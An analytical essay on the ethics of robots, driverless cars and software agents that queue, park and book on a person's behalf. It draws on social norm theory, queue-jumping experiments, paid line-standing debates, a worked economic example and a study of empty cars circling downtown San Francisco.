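# Ethics for robots and software agents that queue, park and book on a person's behalf

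## What delegated agents are and what they are sent to do

On many everyday errands, people compete for the same thing, such as a turn at a counter, a parking space or a restaurant table at eight. People can now send a machine on some of these errands. Suppose a woman tells her household robot to collect a parcel from the corner shop, and the robot finds nine people waiting. It could join the end of the line, or it could drive straight to the counter, since she told it to collect the parcel and never mentioned a line. A neighbour on the same errand would go to the back without thinking, and would struggle to say where he had learned to do that.

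In this example, the woman is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The robot is a *delegated agent*, a robot, vehicle or program that carries out a task for a principal without step-by-step direction. Once it joins the line, it is also a *stand-in*, because it holds a place that she would otherwise have to hold herself. Somebody she paid to wait there would be a stand-in too. The nine people waiting, the shopkeeper and whoever comes through the door next are *third parties*, people affected by the errand who are neither principal nor agent. "Collect the parcel" is a *narrow task*, an instruction that names a goal but omits the social limits on reaching it. If the robot does drive to the counter, it may face a *sanction*, a response that punishes a breach of a norm, such as a glare, a complaint or the shopkeeper's refusal to serve it.

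Almost every instruction leaves out limits on how to carry it out. People omit these limits because a human running the errand would apply them without being told. Researchers have only begun to test whether machines do the same.

### Social norms, laws and private morals

The rule that sends the neighbour to the back is a *social norm*. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives a precise account of what social norms consist of. She first argues that a norm is more than what people regularly do, since people brush their teeth every morning and would continue if everyone else stopped. It is also more than what people think others ought to do, because people often don't act on such beliefs.

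Under her own definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it in that situation on two conditions. The empirical condition is that they expect enough other people to follow the rule. The normative condition is that they believe enough other people expect them to follow it and think they have an obligation to. Some people also need to believe that those others might punish or reward them. The norm exists once enough people have this conditional preference, but they follow it only if they believe the conditions are met, so a norm can exist while hardly anyone obeys it.

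Norms of this sort apply in situations where interests conflict but everybody gains from restraint. Bicchieri's model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a queue, cooperating means waiting your turn and defecting means pushing forward. A player who cares only about the payoff pushes forward whatever the other does, since pushing gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits and 1 instead of 0 if the other pushes.

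A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently. She likes it best when both players wait, then when both push, then when she pushes while the other waits, and least when she waits while the other pushes. Her best choice now depends on what she expects the other player to do, and the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which both push. If she scores her four outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0, and norm followers wait while everyone else pushes, waiting is the better choice whenever she thinks the chance of facing a norm follower is above one half. Each queue-jumper she sees lowers that estimate. Real lines hold more than two people and the scores are only illustrative, but the same mechanism applies. A robot that drives to the counter delays the nine people and also gives them a reason to think that people here no longer wait their turn.

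The robot has no such expectations unless somebody builds in something that serves the same purpose. Bicchieri describes three motives for keeping to a norm: fear of a sanction, the wish to please, and the acceptance of other people's expectations as reasonable. The first two depend on somebody watching who can respond, and she expects them to weaken where people act anonymously. Delegation puts the principal close to that position, because she is at home while the people she inconveniences glare at a machine. Bicchieri remarks in passing that it makes no sense to resent a malfunctioning computer, though one may well resent the seller who ought to have known about the fault. The nine people in the shop have the same difficulty, because the person their grievance concerns is not there.

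Norms are also hard to learn by observation. People mostly comply automatically, on cues they could not list, and many norms forbid something, so there is nothing to see when people comply. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. The norm of returning favours shaped their lives, but an observer counting returned favours would have missed it. A machine that learned from footage of queues would have a milder version of this problem. The footage would show almost nobody pushing in, and the machine could not tell from that alone whether people condemn pushing in or just don't want to do it.

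Laws, unlike norms, are written down and enforced by officials. Breaking a norm brings informal penalties, from gossip to ostracism, and sometimes none. Parking in a disabled driver's bay can bring a fine, but walking to the front of the line in a shop usually breaks no law.

Social norms are harder to separate from private moral views. Bicchieri's test is whether a person would keep following the rule if everybody else gave it up. Someone who would refuse to kill even where there were no laws has a moral reason, which doesn't depend on what others do. Waiting in line is a social norm by this test, because most people would stop waiting their turn if everyone around them pushed. She concedes in a footnote that moral commitments also erode where murder becomes routine, so the difference lies more in people's attitude to a rule than in the rule itself. Norms can also persist after everyone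 has stopped approving of them. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because each believes the others expect it of her. An agent that follows every local norm may therefore take part in a practice that most of the people present would like to end.

In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless argues that explaining norms by building them up from individual attitudes and preferences is unsustainable, and takes Bicchieri's theory as the example of this approach. If Lawless is right, a complete record of what each customer in the shop expects would still leave out part of what queuing is. But Bicchieri's theory has a practical advantage for someone designing an agent, because it breaks a norm into beliefs that the designer can ask people about.

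### Machine ethics and small harms

*Machine ethics* is the study of how to build machines whose own decisions are morally acceptable. Its best-known examples are dilemmas, such as the driverless car that must hit one pedestrian or another. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz asked researchers to look past these and consider whose interests a robot serves when it deals with someone. It might serve the person in front of it, the hospital or relative who bought it, or the wider community. They mention the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a robot looks after an old man's diet and health. It carries out this narrow task to the end, unable to recognize which social norms it might break by going along with him. Much of the research they discuss concerns one robot and one person. That approach doesn't suit the people in a shop where a robot is running an errand, because none of them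 asked the robot for anything.

Errands come up far more often than life-and-death dilemmas. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Few of its cars will ever have to choose between two lives, but every ride has a pick-up and a drop-off, so the cars make more than a million decisions a week about where to stop and whom to delay.

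The harm is also small and spread over many people. If each customer in a shop takes two minutes to serve, a robot that jumps ahead of nine people saves itself eighteen minutes and delays each of them by two, so the total wait is unchanged. If a person did this, nine people would lose time and one would gain it. It is worse when a robot does it, because the eighteen minutes saved are worth very little to anyone when its owner is at home doing something else. Yet none of the nine has lost enough to make a formal complaint worthwhile, and the loss won't appear in any accident report. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the owners of driverless cars to take petty liberties of this kind, which can go on for a long time before anyone adds up the harm.

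An engineer can look up who has right of way at a junction, but no written code sets out how near a robot should stand to a stranger, or whether it may keep a place for someone who is still parking the car.

### Two machines that stood in line

In the 1990s, Yasushi Nakauchi and Reid Simmons tried to write one such rule out in full when they taught Xavier, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, to queue for coffee. They described the work in *Social Behavioral Robot that Stands in Line* (1999) and in a journal article, *A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (2002). They said that robots in public places would have to follow accepted manners. "Robots have to interact with humans, whether they like it or not," they wrote, in a line that Farrar (2002) quoted in *Findings*.

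Andrews, in *The science of queuing*, describes how the robot Xavier worked. It was a waist-high cylinder on hidden wheels with a pair of cameras on top. Its program contained the position of the counter, a method for detecting people and which way they faced, and a figure for personal space. The researchers got that figure by standing in line and averaging the distances at which they grew uncomfortable. To find the end of the line, the robot started at the front and moved alongside it towards the back, stopping at each step to scan for a person, until it found no one. It took that place and moved forward whenever the person ahead did. When its cameras picked up the flat front of the counter instead of someone's legs, it ordered the coffee, put it on a tab and carried it back to whoever had asked for it.

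Xavier queued correctly 70 per cent of the time. It got lost where a line bent sharply, sometimes lined up behind a person who was only standing nearby, and misjudged distances when the customer ahead wore her hair up. It stalled in any situation its program did not cover. Several people lined up behind it, which its makers offered as anecdotal evidence that customers saw it as a member of the community in some sense. This is weak evidence, since those people may have just wanted coffee. But the project does show how much people in a line work out without noticing. It took two researchers and a stereo vision system to program a machine with part of one norm, where to stand, for short lines in one building. The program could not handle a customer in a hurry who asked to go ahead.

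The second machine had almost no program of this kind. In 2015 an Australian, Lucy Kelly, bought an iPhone 6S by sending a telepresence robot, a wheeled stand with a tablet for a face, to the line outside the Apple Store in Sydney while she stayed in her office. The robot was a stand-in only in a loose sense, because a person controls a telepresence robot remotely. But it raised a question of fairness that Xavier's coffee runs had not. Guarino, in *Robot Waiting in Line for iPhone Is Cute Now*, compared it with the chairs that residents of snowy American cities leave in parking spaces they have dug out. He argued that the chair represents an hour of shovelling, while the robot shows only that somebody once bought a robot. He also saw nothing wrong with walking around it, but whoever does that takes Kelly's turn, and she has a place in the line like everyone else. His first point is harder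 to answer. Nobody in Sydney seems to have been angry, and people took selfies with the robot, but it was a novelty and there was only one.

### What people can delegate at the end of 2026

Driverless taxis are the most familiar delegated agents on the street. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's were open to the public in 14 American cities by September, and Mynet Finans' *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* also lists commercial services in China and the United Arab Emirates. Owners cannot yet send a private car across town alone. Tesla plans to sell its Cybercab to private buyers from January 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that Tesla has delayed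 unsupervised driving in cars customers already own until the second quarter of 2027. Even then, it will be available only to owners who add their cars to the company's taxi fleet, and only inside that fleet's zones. Some private cars can already make short manoeuvres alone. 4troxoi's *Σούπερ γιαγιά οδηγεί Tesla και γίνεται viral (+video)* describes a 76-year-old Californian who stands outside her garage and calls her Tesla out with her phone. The car also parks itself when she arrives. She had to take over when it chose a disabled bay, which she said had happened only once.

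Home robots lag behind software agents, which don't have to handle physical objects. More than 60 per cent of the robots that makers shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, by a count in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The same article describes something close to the parcel errand at Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, which uses a sign on its door to ask couriers to hand their deliveries to its two-metre humanoid. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a robot from the Californian company Figure, working in homes new to it, completed 56 per cent of its trials at tidying, folding towels and making beds. NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X, does only basic chores alone, and an employee in a virtual-reality headset steers it through the rest, according to SMARTmania's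 *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. In software, Google demonstrated a program in 2018 that telephoned restaurants to reserve tables, and AI companies now sell agents that operate a web browser and fill in booking forms. Unlike a robot, which can stand in only one line, such an agent can wait in many booking systems at once.

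## Queues: what a line asks of people and what a stand-in changes

Nakauchi and Simmons gave their robot Xavier one rule of queuing, to find the end of the line and stand there. People in a line also follow several other rules. They let whoever came first go first. They stay until their turn comes, so each person spends their own time waiting and takes up only one place. Usually no official enforces these rules, so the people standing nearby have to. A household robot could join at the back every time and still free its owner from the other rules, since she isn't there, loses no time, and could send a second robot if she had one.

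### Why strangers settle on order of arrival

People firmly defend first come, first served, which is a little odd because the rule ignores who is in a hurry and who needs only ten seconds at the counter. Allon and Hanany (2012), in *Cutting in Line*, explain this with a game. Each customer decides whether to join at the end or cut in, and anyone they try to cut in front of decides whether to allow it. Some requests are urgent or quick, but nobody can check this beforehand. If the customers meet only once, the only stable outcome is strict order of arrival, with every attempt to cut in refused, because a customer who lets a stranger in loses time and has no later chance to get it back.

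Customers who meet repeatedly can do better than strict order if they rank people by how much a minute of waiting matters to them, multiplied by how quickly the counter can serve them. If a woman with a one-minute question stands behind a man with ten minutes of business, letting her through saves her ten minutes and delays him by one. Everyone is sometimes the one let through and sometimes the one who waits, so over time everyone gains. The threat of going back to strict order keeps people honest because lies tend to come out, for example when a "quick question" takes twenty minutes or a man who said he had a train to catch is seen in a restaurant. Allon and Hanany mention a paediatrician in Haifa whose sign asked patients to let urgent cases go ahead. They show that the arrangement can survive even if only the person directly behind a cheat notices, provided that people who see a breach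 start refusing to let others ahead, so that the refusals spread.

A robot fits badly into this exchange of favours. It loses almost nothing by waiting, so it ought to let nearly everyone past unless its owner urgently needs what it is fetching. If it asks to go ahead, the people it asks cannot find out later whether its owner was really in a hurry.

### Who objects when somebody pushes in

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist famous for his obedience experiments, and three colleagues published the best-known field test of queue norms in 1986. Dean describes the procedure in *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*. Milgram's assistants went to 129 lines in New York, at betting shops, railway stations and elsewhere. An intruder stepped between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The intruder left after a minute,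 or sooner if somebody objected. Some trials had two intruders. In others, one or two "buffers", colleagues who had joined the line properly, stood directly behind where the intruder entered and did nothing.

In *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014) reproduce counts of how people in line reacted to intruders. Nobody reacted in about half the lines. Somebody took physical action in 10 per cent, from tapping the intruder on the shoulder to pushing them out. People spoke up in 21 per cent and showed their displeasure with stares or gestures in 15 per cent. With one intruder and no buffers, the person directly behind objected 36 per cent of the time, the next person 14 per cent, and nobody further back did. With two intruders, the person directly behind objected 87 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because each rests on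 only about twenty lines.

The pattern depends partly on how much each person could lose. According to Andrews, Milgram reasoned that someone who cuts in at the head of a line of ten doubles the first person's wait but adds only a tenth to the last person's. People further back would also have to step out of line to complain, and might lose their own place.

But being delayed cannot explain why the person directly ahead of a lone intruder, who loses nothing, objected 23 per cent of the time. Marie Helweg-Larsen and Barbara LoMonaco found something similar among U2 fans queuing for a concert. According to the British Psychological Society, the fans said they would be just as upset by someone pushing in behind them as in front. The researchers allowed that self-interest may still play a part, since disorder anywhere in the line could threaten a fan's own position.

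*The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) argues that lines stay orderly because many people are "strong reciprocators", who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Legal scholars usually explain informal order by pointing to close-knit groups whose members can punish one another later, but people in a line are mostly strangers who will never meet again. Milgram's figures fit a mixture of reciprocity and personal loss, since people with nothing to lose sometimes object, but most objections come from the person with the most to lose.

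The buffer trials are the most relevant to machines. With one intruder and two buffers, objections fell to 5 per cent of lines, and all came from people ahead of the intruder. A robot that holds a place and ignores what happens in front of it acts as a buffer. It weakens the protection of everyone behind it, because it stands where the person best able to object would be. Guarino asks whether such a robot would roll over the intruder's toes. A designer could have it say that the line starts further back, though it would have trouble doing more than that.

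Milgram also found a deterrent that takes effect before anyone else reacts. Andrews reports that pushing in exhausted Milgram and his students, as did an earlier study in which they asked strangers for their subway seats. They were anxious, sweaty and embarrassed, and Milgram called the experience "wrenching". Dread of this feeling presumably prevents a good deal of queue-jumping. A robot doesn't feel that dread, and neither does its owner at home.

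### Holding a place for somebody who is away

People already use stand-ins in long lines. In August 1967 the psychologist Leon Mann studied one of the overnight lines for tickets at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. About 10,000 people stood in 22 lines on the last morning of the sale, and nine assistants interviewed 216 of them between six and eight o'clock. Some fans had organized shifts in which one person held up to four places while the others were away.

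Krawczyk and colleagues report that 39 per cent of those interviewed among the first hundred or so people in a line belonged to a shift system, against 23 per cent in the next hundred and 25 per cent further back. Only 25, 35 and 24 per cent of these groups, respectively, considered place-keeping permissible. Near the front, then, more people took part in shifts than approved of place-keeping. They may have thought of their own arrangement as a fair exception, or taken the question to mean something looser, such as saving a spot for a friend who had not yet arrived. Near the front, 46 per cent had seen others react with hostility to an attempt to push in, compared with 27 per cent at the back.

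Mann and K. F. Taylor looked at a sale at the same ground with 12,500 tickets, 22 lines and a limit of four tickets per person. If everyone bought four, the tickets would last until about the 142nd person in each line. An extra person near the front delayed most people by a few minutes but left whoever stood 142nd without tickets.

People seem to object much less to someone keeping a place for a friend when nothing is going to run out. Bernd Schmitt, Laurette Dubé and France Leclerc (1992) had an accomplice step in front of people at the ticket counters of Grand Central station in New York, in 120 trials. When he simply cut in, 37 per cent of the people he stepped in front of reacted if they were last in line, and 60 per cent reacted if two others stood behind them. When he posed as a friend of someone already in line, the figures were 10 and 13 per cent.

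These cases give only limited support for sending a robot, because the people whose places were held did some of the waiting themselves. The Melbourne fans took turns. A man who went home to sleep had already stood in line for some hours, or was about to, and his group held his place on that understanding. At the station, the friend who joined late had let somebody else do the earlier waiting but stood in the line from then on. A robot never needs relieving, so its owner need not wait at all.

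### Offering money to go ahead

To test whether people in a line would mind if someone paid to get ahead, Oberholzer-Gee (2006, *A Market for Time Fairness and Efficiency in Waiting Lines*) offered randomly selected customers up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. A majority agreed to wait longer, and more agreed when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money.

It seems odd that the size of the offer mattered if people didn't want the money. Oberholzer-Gee points to considerations of efficiency and to an obligation not to exploit a situation in which demand exceeds supply. The most natural reading is that people took a larger offer as a sign that the stranger had a greater need to get ahead, and they responded to that need. Letting the stranger in also made everyone behind them wait longer, and nobody had asked those people.

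People don't examine such signals closely. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Krawczyk and colleagues also summarize, 60 per cent of people let a stranger use a photocopier first when she gave no reason. When she said only that she had to make copies, 93 per cent did, and when she said she was in a rush, 94 per cent did. A person who gives a thin reason risks embarrassment, and one who offers $10 loses the money if the other person accepts. An agent that can produce excuses all day without embarrassment would soon wear out this goodwill, and people would be less willing to believe the next person with a real emergency.

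### The dispute over hired line-standers

In Washington, some people pay others to wait in line for them. The law professor Dale Carpenter queued on a cold night in 2013 for a seat at the Supreme Court and found that most of the people ahead of him were holding places for someone else. He told The New York Times that many of them seemed to be homeless or very poor. The rate was about $50 an hour, part of which went to a company. Seats went for as much as $6,000, which at that rate would pay for 120 hours, or five full days, of waiting.

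The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to paid line-standing for two reasons. The first is fairness. He told PBS, in an interview that Raw Story (2012) reported, that everyone in a democracy should have equal access to congressional hearings and Supreme Court arguments, and that line-standing companies make it harder for less privileged citizens to get in. The second is that selling some things corrupts them. He argues that market values can "crowd out or corrode important values", and that putting a price on a seat in a public court turns something citizens share into a luxury. This second objection would still apply if everyone had the same income.

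Defenders of markets can answer the fairness objection by pointing out that some people can't wait in line. A nurse on night shifts or a father with small children cannot spend a night outside the court, while a student can. A line favours people with spare time, and it isn't obvious that this is fairer than favouring people with spare money. Hiring a stand-in also moves money from people who have plenty to people who have very little. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves out the person who was next in line. If a lobbyist who would never have queued himself hires a stand-in, he takes a seat from someone who had no part in the deal.

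Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski offer a general reply to the corruption objection in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They argue that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. On this principle, if a daughter may hold a place for her father as a favour, a stranger may hold it for a wage. Anyone who objects to the stranger has to find something wrong with the place-holding itself, or with how the parties carry it out. Brennan and Jaworski add that what a payment expresses depends largely on convention, which varies. The argument is strong against the idea that money corrupts any activity it pays for, but it is less useful against the person who went home, because her complaint was not about the money.

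In October 2015 the Supreme Court adopted a compromise. It prohibited lawyers in the Supreme Court Bar from using line-standers for the seats reserved for them, but members of the public could still hire as many as they liked, according to Fortune (2015). Sandel's argument supports nearly the opposite rule, since he was worried about the public seats. A writer at Above the Law, a legal blog, dismissed his view as that of a "hyper-idealist" but admitted that the hiring had become excessive.

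### What carries over to a machine

The best argument for hired line-standing is the wage, and replacing the person with a robot removes it. The $50 an hour that went partly to somebody sleeping on the pavement now goes to a manufacturer and an electricity company.

Brennan and Jaworski's principle that payment makes no moral difference to an act that was acceptable anyway doesn't settle the matter either. The daughter and the hired stranger both give up their evening, but a robot gives up nothing. Economists describe a queue as a way of letting people work for a good by standing in line (Clemson University lecture notes, 2005). A hired stand-in still does that work, but when a robot queues, nobody does. Whether anyone needed to do it depends on what the line is for, which the principle doesn't address.

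Sandel's fairness objection applies to robots while they are expensive and weakens as they get cheaper. A machine that costs a dollar an hour would do those five days for $120. More people could afford that than $6,000, including some whom the line has always shut out, such as those who cannot stand for long. His corruption objection has to change, because no one at the court is selling a place and so there is no price to object to. But the robots would still remove the rough equality of a line in which a senator's aide and a schoolteacher both have to stand in the cold, whether or not any money changes hands.

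The strongest argument for using a robot to stand in line is that it saves people hours that would mostly be wasted. Whether it saves that time depends on how many other people have one.

### Ten items, twenty people and some robots

In an invented example, a shop gives away 10 items when it opens, and 20 people want one. Each of them values an item at $30, but they value an hour of their time differently, from $5 for the first person and $6 for the second, rising by $1 each time to $24 for the last.

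People come earlier and earlier to get ahead of one another, until only ten still think it worthwhile. For the person whose time is worth $15 an hour, a two-hour wait uses up $30 of time, so she gives up once the wait is any longer. The person at $14 an hour stays, because the wait uses up only about $28. The wait therefore settles just above two hours, and the ten people at $5 to $14 an hour get the items. Together they spend $190 worth of time on goods worth $300, which leaves $110.

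Now the five people at $20 to $24 get robots that cost $1 an hour to run. The robots take five of the ten places, leaving five for people who queue in person. The wait rises until the person at $10 gives up, at just above three hours. The people at $5 to $9 still get an item but wait an hour longer. Those at $10 to $14 now get nothing.

| Who has a robot | Length of the wait | Who gets the items | Value left after waiting costs |
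|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Just over 2 hours | People at $5 to $14 | $110 |
| The five at $20 to $24 | Just over 3 hours | People at $5 to $9 and the five owners | $180 |
| The ten at $15 to $24 | Just over 6 hours | The ten owners | $240 |
| Everybody | About 30 hours | Any ten of the twenty | Nothing |

The second row is better than the first by economists' usual measure, the total left over, which rises from $110 to $180. But all ten people who used to get an item are worse off. The five who stay in the line lose $5 to $9 each, and the five who drop out lose $2 to $10 each. Each robot owner gains about $27. The owners could compensate all ten and still be $70 ahead, but nothing makes them do it, and the people in line can't ask them to because the owners aren't there.

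The last row is surprising. With ten robots there is one for every item, and they only have to outlast the people, the most patient of whom gives up at six hours. With an eleventh, robots have to outlast other robots. No owner has a reason to withdraw until the wait has cost $30, which takes thirty hours at a dollar an hour. The ten winning robots then spend $300 to collect $300 worth of goods. The robots save people from waiting, but running them wastes at least as much as the waiting did.

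In the original line, the items went to the people who gave up least by waiting. That was a crude measure, though it tended to favour people on low pay. When everybody has a robot, small differences between the machines and their owners decide who gets the items. An owner with cheaper electricity can keep a robot in line a little longer, and an owner with three robots can take three places. If the shop forbids queuing before six in the morning, the items go to whoever lives nearest or has the fastest robot. These differences have little to do with who wants the item or who has gone to any trouble for it.

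The example leaves out that people value items differently and rarely know how much other people's time is worth. If the robots' owners wanted the items far more than others did, the robots would also have the benefit of moving the items to people who valued them more. But the saving turns into a loss whenever there are more robots than items and waiting is still the only way to compete, whatever the exact figures.

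### Which remedies hold up

A shop could insist on one place per person. This would stop somebody from sending three robots, and it is easy to defend because people already expect it of one another. It would have changed nothing in the example, where each owner sent a single robot. The shop would also need to check names, since it can't tell by looking whether two identical robots have the same owner.

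The shop could instead require the customer to be present at the counter. If she only has to collect the item, the robot can still do the waiting and she can drive over for the last five minutes, which cost her $2 at $24 an hour. To bring back the two-hour line, the shop must require whoever collects the item to have also done the waiting, which is roughly what the Supreme Court asked of its lawyers. Clark and Kim (2007), in *Paying vs. waiting in the pursuit of specific egalitarianism*, studied rationing by waiting as a way to share out a particular good more equally than money would. They found that its results are at risk if people can resell the good, but that a policymaker may be able to preserve them by making resale costly. Requiring the collector to have waited does much the same for places in a line. But it also turns away people who can't stand for two hours, who have the best case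 for sending a machine, so the rule needs exceptions and somebody to judge them.

In a lottery, the shop draws ten names from the twenty, so nobody waits and the full $300 of value remains. Each person has an even chance of an item worth $30, which is worth $15 on average. In the line without robots, the people on $5, $6 and $7 an hour did better than that, so they would have reason to vote against a lottery. Once the five robots arrive, even the person on $5 an hour is left with slightly less than $15 after waiting just over three hours. All fifteen people without a robot would then do better under the lottery, and only the five owners, who keep about $27 each, would prefer the line. A weakness of lotteries is that entry is free, so people who barely want the item enter too, and one person can enter many times unless the shop checks names.

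*Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* (2024) distinguishes scarcity, in which some people will never get the good, from a bottleneck, in which everyone can have it but not all at once. Under scarcity, it argues, fairness means sharing out the chance of getting the good, which a lottery does best. It finds merit in queues for other cases. The ten items and the Melbourne tickets are scarce, while the coffee counter and the corner shop with the parcel are bottlenecks. Oberholzer-Gee told Freakonomics Radio that queues are a way to handle short-term fluctuations in demand, which describes the coffee and parcel lines well.

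At a bottleneck a stand-in does far less harm. If the woman's robot goes to the back of the line in the corner shop, the nine people ahead of it lose nothing. Those who come later wait two minutes longer, as they would have if she had come herself. As the economist Steven Landsburg pointed out on the same programme, anyone who joins a line delays later arrivals without fully accounting for it. But she might not have joined the line herself. People often leave when they see a long line because they don't want to waste their time, which researchers call balking. An owner whose robot does the waiting has no reason to balk, so lines would grow even where nothing runs out.

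Appointments work better for bottlenecks than for scarcity. Andrews describes a university bookstore where an app shows students their place in line while they browse and texts them when their turn comes. If a student doesn't appear, it texts the next person. Nobody has to stand in line, so there would be little reason to send a robot. But where slots are scarce, people compete for them at the moment they are released. The first to click gets the table or the ticket, and a program clicks faster than any person. Holding a slot also costs nothing unless the business charges for missed appointments, so an agent can take four and let its owner choose one at the last minute.

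## Parking and waiting cars

Anyone who drives to a shop has to park before going in, either in a paid space or in a free one further away. Cities have come to depend on this because parking fees discourage driving. In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, the transport planner Adam Millard-Ball (2019) notes that parking on trips to a city centre usually costs far more than fuel, so it deters driving more than any other expense. In the centre of Portland, Oregon, a fee of $6 a day cut the share of commuters who drove alone from 62 to 46 per cent. Only a handful of cities, including London, Singapore and Stockholm, charge drivers for using busy roads, and elsewhere the parking fee is the nearest substitute.

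A car that can drive with nobody inside removes this constraint. The owner gets out at the door, and the car waits wherever it is cheapest, which may be in other people's way.

### Brooks's four errands

In 2017 Brooks described four liberties that owners might take with a self-driving car. One occurred to him while he was driving up and down a hundred metres of Massachusetts Avenue in Cambridge, waiting for a space so that he could ship a heavy package from a UPS store. A self-driving car would have let him go in and leave it circling. Drivers expect one another to use a traffic lane to get somewhere. A driver looking for a space stretches that rule, but he is wasting his own time and will soon give up or try another branch. An owner who sends an empty car to circle has no such reason to stop, and the car delays the people stuck behind it.

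Another owner runs into a Starbucks and leaves the car where stopping isn't allowed, perhaps blocking someone, because it will move if anybody needs to get past. Drivers are normally expected not to block people or, if they must, to stay with the car and keep it short. A self-driving car can get out of the way, but only after it has held somebody up. Brooks expects that owners will be able to set how uncomfortable things must get before the car moves. Each person it blocks loses a few seconds, and he imagines supermarket car parks full of badly parked cars during a storm.

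A family with two self-driving cars is going to an evening event where parking is scarce. Earlier in the day, they send one car to take the closest space it can find. The other drops them at the door and goes home. When the event ends, the parked car is nearby, while everybody else waits for theirs to get through the traffic. The family has ignored the expectation that people take a space only when they need it, and everyone who looked for parking near the venue that day had one fewer space available.

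At some schools, parents line up in their cars before the end of the school day, and teachers bring the children out to the cars in order of arrival. Brooks expects the first families with driverless cars to send the cars early with no one inside. Like sending a robot to queue in a shop, this breaks the rule that people wait in person to hold their place. The other parents have to come earlier or leave later. Teachers also have more work, because there is no parent in the car to help with the child seat.

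### Claims on an empty space

Sending a car ahead is the hardest of these to condemn, because people already hold spaces, and other drivers don't always respect the claim. In Robohub's *Robocar parking* (2015), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, described how drivers behave in a full car park. They follow departing shoppers at walking pace, hoping to get their spot, then block the lane while they wait for it. They treat the spot as theirs, but other drivers sometimes steal it. Templeton thought a machine could learn these rules, since people learn them by parking, but he knew of nobody who had tried to teach one.

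Some drivers send a passenger ahead to stand in a parking space while they drive round the block. The passenger has a weaker claim to the space than someone who has dug it out of the snow and left a chair in it, the Chicago custom of "dibs" that Guarino defended. She has done no digging, and the driver she turns away already has a car there. If people tolerate this, it is probably because she stays only a few minutes and has to face whoever wants the space.

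The family's car has one advantage over both of them, since it is legally parked and got there first. But nobody worked for the space, nobody is there to argue with, and the car stays all day to save its owners a few minutes in the evening. Other drivers may also be less willing to yield a space to an empty car. All-day parking is an old problem. Millard-Ball recalls that Oklahoma City installed the first parking meter in 1935, after employees began filling the spaces outside shops all day.

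A meter would discourage the family too. Eight hours at $2.94 an hour, the average he gives for paid parking in downtown San Francisco, would cost about $24, and some families would decide to wait ten minutes for their car instead. On an unmetered street the space is free. A driver could always have left a car there in the morning and taken the bus home, but most people wouldn't go to that trouble.

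### Where an empty car can wait most cheaply

Millard-Ball worked out what self-driving cars would do if each took the cheapest option. He used data from San Francisco's transport model on 86,453 car trips to downtown on a typical weekday in 2015. About 61 per cent of the drivers paid to park, at an average of $2.94 an hour. He assumed that people own their cars and that the cars are electric, so driving costs $0.13 a kilometre. He considered three ways a car could avoid the parking fee.

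The car can drive to a free space on the street. A typical block with free two-hour parking is 5.6 km from the Ferry Building, on the waterfront, so the round trip costs $1.46, the same as half an hour of paid parking. The cost hardly depends on how long the owner stays, since the car can move to another space whenever the two hours run out. Millard-Ball estimates that about 35,000 free street spaces across the city are empty, more than enough for the roughly 18,200 cars that pay to park downtown at the busiest time.

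The car can go home, but this suits only people who live nearby. The average distance is 18.3 km each way, so the round trip costs about $4.76 plus any bridge toll.

Or it can keep driving. His estimate of what this costs is close to

c = 0.23 + 0.12s

where c is the cost of an hour's driving in dollars and s is the speed in kilometres per hour. The 23 cents pay for electrical systems that run even when the car is standing still. At 20 km/h an hour costs about $2.74, hardly less than a parking space. At 14 km/h, the average on downtown's main streets in the afternoon rush, it costs $1.98, and at 2 km/h it costs 48 cents. A slow car uses more energy per kilometre, but it covers so few kilometres that the hour is cheap. A car with time to kill should therefore look for a traffic jam.

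Other empty cars will also be looking for a slow street. Suppose that at every junction each car turns into the slowest-moving street. Its arrival slows that street a little more, which makes the street more attractive to the next car. Without communicating, the cars eventually all end up creeping round the same few blocks, and each owner saves money because the other cars are there.

Millard-Ball tested this in a traffic simulator by adding 7,500 empty cars to a map of downtown, one every two seconds. Each car followed the slowest-street rule but occasionally turned at random, and it avoided streets close to gridlock so that it could get back to its owner. The cars' speed had fallen below 2 km/h by the time 4,000 were circling, which is fewer than 15 per cent of the number that park downtown at the peak. Cars moved about 5 km/h faster in a comparison run where they turned at random. When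 he let cars enter the nearly gridlocked streets too, speeds fell below 0.5 km/h. The simulation left out all other traffic, so real streets would be slower.

He then gave every trip its cheapest option, with circling priced at 48 cents an hour.

| What the car does | Share of trips | Average cost per trip | Extra driving per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks as before, because parking is already free | 39% | $0.00 | None |
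| Drives to a free street space | 13% | $1.34 | 10.3 km |
| Goes home | 8% | $0.65 | 5.0 km |
| Circles | 40% | $0.64 | 2.7 km |

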